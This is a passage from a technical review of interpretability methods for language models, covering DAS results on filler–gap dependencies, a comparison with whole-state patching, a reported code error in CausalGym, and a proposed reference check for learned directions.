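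Boguraev and colleagues also applied the same directions to two control tasks without a filler–gap dependency. One was subject–verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs that take an object with verbs that do not (*liked* / *ran*), and its expected next tokens, *him* and a full stop, were the same as in some of the filler–gap tasks. At every word they tested in single-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly more strongly to filler–gap constructions left out of training than to either control.

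The second control bears on the main worry about DAS. If the directions only pushed the model toward a full stop, they should work in this control too. However, the control tests this only at the verb, because at the earlier words Boguraev and colleagues deliberately made the base and source differ in ways that do not affect the answer (*Last night* / *Yesterday*), so an interchange had no relevant information to carry over.

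The directions transferred better when the fillers in training and testing were both animate (*who*) or both inanimate (*what*), although standard accounts of filler–gap grammar do not make this distinction. Directions from single-clause sentences also lost much of their effect in the middle of two-clause sentences and recovered only toward the final verb. The model's representation is therefore partly shared, but less abstract than a single grammatical rule would be.

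This study extends CausalGym's filler–gap result to more constructions and larger models, but it covers only fully trained models, so it cannot confirm the training stages. Kumon and Yanaka object that some of its test words overlap with its training words. When they tested DAS on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, its results varied greatly, while those of whole-state patching stayed stable. They also found a shared filler–gap mechanism with whole-state patching, so the conclusion that the constructions share structure does not depend on DAS.

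### Learning from a child's amount of text

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, also studied training, but with much less text. Their model has the design of GPT-2 small and was trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age twelve. The text came from the BabyLM challenge, a research competition for models trained on similarly small amounts of text, and included speech to children, conversations and simplified encyclopedia articles. They trained one-direction DAS at 19 checkpoints between 1 million and 100 million tokens, at all 12 layers and six word positions, with at least six random seeds. They studied ordinary questions (*What did the student read?*) and topicalization, which children almost never hear.

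| Tokens read | Highest log odds-ratio, questions |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 0.8 |
| 10 million | about 3 |
| 100 million | 10.56 |

Topicalization reached 9.79 at 100 million tokens. A direction trained on topicalization scored 7.82 on questions, and one trained on questions scored 6.21 on topicalization. Over this whole range, directions scored an average of 1.33 higher on their own construction than on the other, which is consistent with the partly shared representation in the larger models. The better transfer from topicalization to questions does not fit the 2025 account, in which rare constructions rely on mechanisms the model has developed for common ones. On that account, directions trained on questions should have transferred better.

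The scores rose steadily across the checkpoints, which counts against a general claim that models learn such mechanisms suddenly. This does not directly contradict the 2024 result, because Desai and Nair tracked how large the effect was, while Arora and colleagues tracked which words it passed through. The effect could grow steadily even if the words it passes through change abruptly.

The two studies also differ on how much text a model needs to form a filler–gap mechanism. Arora and colleagues place the first filler–gap stage at step 2,000, which is after about 4.2 billion tokens, since Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia on about 2.1 million tokens per step. The smaller model had a score above 10 after 100 million tokens. The difference is probably due in part to the sentences, since only four words separate the filler from the gap in *What did the doctor like?*, compared with nine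 in the sentence about the forged painting. The training steps in the 2024 study therefore apply to one construction in one model and do not show when language models in general learn filler–gap dependencies.

Desai and Nair interpret a score above 8 as a sign of a strong mechanism, based on the scores in CausalGym. That threshold is doubtful because they take the best layer, whereas CausalGym averages over all layers, and because DAS can reach such scores in CausalGym on tasks the model does poorly. Their four experiments also include no control construction like those of Boguraev and colleagues. Children are sensitive to filler–gap dependencies by 18 months, but the model showed only weak effects at 10 million tokens, which Desai and Nair equate with the input of a child aged two to five. They conclude that people must bring some language-specific bias to learning. The comparison would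 be firmer if they had measured how much of each DAS score the model itself produces.

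## Scores re-measured against copying the whole state

A result in CausalGym's appendix seems odd given its ranking of methods. Besides the seven methods, Arora and colleagues scored whole-state patching, which carries over the entire difference between the two vectors. They call it "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested". In the 6.9-billion-parameter model it averages 4.20, so it typically multiplies the odds in favour of the source's next word by about 67. DAS averages 9.95, although it changes the vector along only a single direction.

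In the published tables, the median ratio of DAS's score to that of whole-state patching is between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size, not just the largest. DAS scores higher than whole-state patching in 251 of the 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other six methods together do so in only 112 of 1,740 entries. On one task, which requires tracking *what* across four embedded clauses, the largest model prefers the correct word only 52% of the time. Whole-state patching scores 0.32 there, and DAS scores 4.44.

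In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether this excess comes from the network or from the way DAS learns its direction.

### How a part can exceed the whole

The effect of a small change to a state depends on the change itself and on how strongly the output responds to movement in each direction. The gradient **g** describes that response. If the output responds in a straight line, the two interventions have these effects on the log odds:

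whole-state patching: **g** · (**s** − **b**)

interchange along **a**: (**g** · **a**) × (**a** · (**s** − **b**))

Any vector is the sum of its components along a full set of perpendicular directions, so the effects of interchanges along all those directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. An interchange along one direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching only if the other directions together move the output back toward the base's word.

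Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a two-dimensional example. If the state change from base to source is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1), the most effective single direction bisects the angle between them and is about (0.924, 0.383).

| Intervention | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best single direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

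The source sentence does not change the second entry. The best direction moves that entry by 0.354 because it points partly toward something that affects the output, and the remainder moves the entry back by the same amount. The extra 0.207 therefore comes from a movement that is absent from the difference between the two sentences, so it does not show that the direction isolates the feature more cleanly.

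An interchange along the actual change, (1, 0), has an effect of 1. The difference in means finds this direction if every pair of sentences changes the state along the same line. A method that describes the change accurately should then match whole-state patching, not beat it. But matching it does not prove that a direction is correct, since an interchange along the gradient also has an effect of 1.

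The possible excess grows with the angle θ between the state change and the gradient. When all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest effect of a single direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is

½ (1 + 1 ÷ cos θ)

At 45 degrees, the formula gives the 1.207 in the example. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. The formula uses no trained direction, and its predictions differed from the largest effect they could find by a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which compresses its final scores and so responds less linearly.

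### Changing only the training objective

The geometry allows a direction with an excess, but the training objective may not lead DAS to it. To test whether it does, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with several objectives from the same random starting directions. They first used the last layer's output vector at the last token. The prediction depends only on this vector, so copying all of it reproduces the source's output exactly. The effect of whole-state patching therefore equals the total effect here, and any larger effect is an excess.

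The experiment covered 90 tasks, including CausalGym's 29, and fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With CausalGym's cross-entropy objective, DAS reached a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With a squared error that penalises distance from the total effect in either direction, the median distance was 3.0%. On CausalGym's tasks, cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in all 404 combinations of task and model.

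Cross-entropy has this effect because it keeps falling until the source's next word has a probability of one. The model rarely assigns a probability that high, even on the source sentence. DAS can therefore lower its loss by making the word more probable than it is when the model runs on the source sentence.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also ruled out unfinished training as the cause, since DAS scored about the same after ten passes through the training data as after one. They then tested whether whole-state patching carries over a second difference between the sentences that works against the first. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the base and source can differ in noun as well as number (*senators* / *minister*). When only the number differed, cross-entropy DAS still had a per-model median of 1.20–2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17–2.09 on the original pairs. This rules out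 the change of noun, but some other feature of the plural form could still oppose number.

The excess requires a direction that works for all the pairs at once. On a task with twenty different names as possible answers, the best single direction fell short of the total effect in every model. With sixteen or more directions, DAS exceeded the total effect again.

The reference is less simple inside the network, because a single site usually carries only part of the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compared DAS with whole-state patching at the same site in six models of up to one billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, and the median excess at those sites was 0.14 times the total effect.

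DAS still ended above whole-state patching at most sites when cross-entropy was replaced with a squared error whose target was the total effect, because a single site often produces much less than the total. With the effect of whole-state patching at that site as the target, DAS ended close to whole-state patching. The excess therefore depends more on the objective's target than on the use of cross-entropy.

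Much of the excess inside the network depends on changes in attention weights, as it does at *No* in the negative polarity map. Holding all later attention weights at their values in the base run removed 58% of the summed excess, but only about 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. The straight-line account is also weaker here, since at least one DAS training run at each of 4,894 sites exceeded the largest effect it predicts for a single direction.

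### The code error and the corrected ranking

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that CausalGym's released code passes the token positions of the base and source in the wrong order. The mistake is harmless when the region ends at the same position in both sentences, as it does in all ten negative polarity and filler–gap tasks. In the other 19 tasks, the positions differ for 12–100% of the training pairs.

Suppose the base is *The lawyers lost the plans*, the source is *While the lawyers lost the plans*, and each word is one token. The word *lawyers* is second in the base and third in the source. With the positions swapped, the code reads the second word of the source, *the*, and the third word of the base, *lost*. The probe and the difference in means then learn their directions partly from the wrong words' vectors. DAS trains through the faulty intervention and can adapt to it, which probably explains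 why the error hurt it less.

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the code with and without the error on the five Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. On the three largest of these, the uncorrected code reproduced the published scores, except for some of LDA's. They could not check the two smallest models this way, because new weights had replaced the original ones in February 2026. On two control tasks that the error did not affect, the correction did not change the scores of any method without a random element.

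The table shows each method's score divided by the score for whole-state patching. The first column uses average published scores, and the second gives the range of medians across the five re-run models.

| Method | 10 unaffected tasks, 6.9B | 19 affected tasks, corrected, 14M–410M |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.48 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Linear probe | 0.96 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Difference in means | 0.96 | 0.96–0.98 |
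| *k*-means | 0.74 | 0.12–0.36 |
| PCA | 0.70 | 0.12–0.36 |

Before the correction, the difference in means reached only 0.58–0.78 of the effect of whole-state patching on the affected tasks. After the correction, it scores almost the same as the probe, and both have nearly the full effect of whole-state patching, which is a better result for these two simple methods than the published ranking suggests. DAS still ranks first on all 19 tasks at all five sizes, so the error did not create its lead. Corrected scores are still missing for the models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, though the unaffected tasks show the same pattern at those sizes.

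DAS's lead also does not come from choosing better regions. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps of all 29 tasks in six models and applied whole-state patching at the regions where DAS scored best. Whole-state patching did about as well there as at its own best regions. Practically all of the lead is therefore the amount by which DAS exceeds the effect of copying the network's whole state at the same regions.

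Tanyel and Ayvaz say they have informed CausalGym's authors of the error.

Whole-state patching also scores higher than DAS on selectivity, CausalGym's own correction for DAS's flexibility, with 4.36 against 2.48 in the largest model. Across the nine model sizes, DAS is more selective on the median task only at 14 and 31 million parameters. The two cleft tasks, where the control words are far from neutral, raise the figure for whole-state patching, but without them it is still 3.78, against 2.51 for DAS. A control task corrects the score for a task as a whole, while whole-state patching gives a reference at every site.

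### Is the extra effect an illusion?

The re-examination is relevant to an older dispute. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described what they called an interpretability illusion. An intervention along a learned direction can combine a part of the state that changes with the input but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but doesn't change with the input. Variation in the first part then activates the second, which is normally dormant.

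The two-dimensional example becomes this case if the gradient is (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). The state changes only in its first entry and the output depends only on its second, so patching the whole state has no effect. An interchange along the direction halfway between the two axes has an effect of ½.

Makelov and his co-authors found such a direction in a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, an interchange along that direction inside one layer's MLP (the component that processes each token separately) reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole output increased it by 8%.

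In the same study, another direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector, yet Makelov and his co-authors judged it largely faithful to the model's computation. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector and still have other evidence in its favour. The effect of an illusory direction can also be no larger than that of the whole state, and in one of their toy models the two are exactly equal.

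Zhengxuan Wu and six co-authors, among them Arora, Potts and Geiger, replied that a well-supported case of such an effect could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation should cover. A dormant pathway belongs in a description of everything a network could do under intervention, but it does not help explain how the model handles ordinary sentences that do not activate it. CausalGym's case studies trace how the model carries information from *No* to *any* in ordinary sentences, so whole-state patching is the more relevant reference for them. As Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, it cannot settle what counts as an illusion.

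Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a broader problem with claims of this kind in 2025. Such claims depend on an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's states and the variables of a proposed algorithm. They showed that if the map can be any function, researchers learn nothing from finding a match between network and algorithm. CausalGym avoids that extreme by allowing only one linear direction, but the excess can occur even with one direction. Sutter and colleagues had also noticed that a linear map can sometimes give higher accuracy than the network achieves, and suggested that the map may have learned the task.

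### When accuracy hides the excess

Two other benchmarks, RAVEL (2024) and MIB (2025), mostly score interventions by accuracy, the share of examples in which the altered model gives the intended answer. In MIB, as in CausalGym, supervised methods do better at finding features. This agreement does not show whether supervised methods have a larger effect than copying the whole state, because accuracy does not measure how strongly the model favors the intended answer.

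Suppose whole-state patching makes the source's word twice as likely as the base's word, and DAS makes it a thousand times as likely. Both interventions count as correct, so if this happens on every example, both score 100% despite the difference. Accuracy can show that DAS has the larger effect only where whole-state patching gets some examples wrong.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS exceeded the total effect at the last state before the output in 1,103 combinations of task and model. Its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in 555 of these, and both methods had perfect accuracy in 317. The counts come from Tanyel and Ayvaz's own tasks and don't directly measure the methods in MIB's ranking.

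Whole-state patching is also the wrong baseline for some of RAVEL's tests, which use facts about things such as cities. Some of these tests require an intervention to change one attribute, such as a city's language, without changing others, such as its continent. Copying the whole vector changes all of them, so it is bound to fail. A method that does better on these tests may have separated the attributes, which is what RAVEL is meant to reward. CausalGym's pairs don't require an intervention to leave other attributes unchanged.

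### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers who report the effect of a learned direction also take three steps:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the layer, and use whichever gives the site the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it by itself as stronger evidence about the site.
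3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention weights frozen. In their main example, a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model has to sum up the movie review *I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it* as *great* or *terrible*. They express each effect as a multiple of the total effect.

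| Site | DAS | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sweet*, layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| *cherished*, layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

On the DAS scores alone, *cherished* at layer 10 looks more important than *sweet* at layer 8. The reference reverses that order.

The ratio should be reported with an interval. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that a direction for sentiment had 109.8% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may not have been larger than that of replacing the whole input.

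A ratio below one is not evidence against a method either, because a feature may take effect only together with another region. The reference can miss information that the network spreads over three or more regions, or over the earlier tokens of a long region. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only models without instruction tuning, and inside the network they trained only single directions. The check takes little compute, at most five patched runs of the model per test pair at each site. They have released a library, OwnEffect, that computes the figures for a direction from any method.
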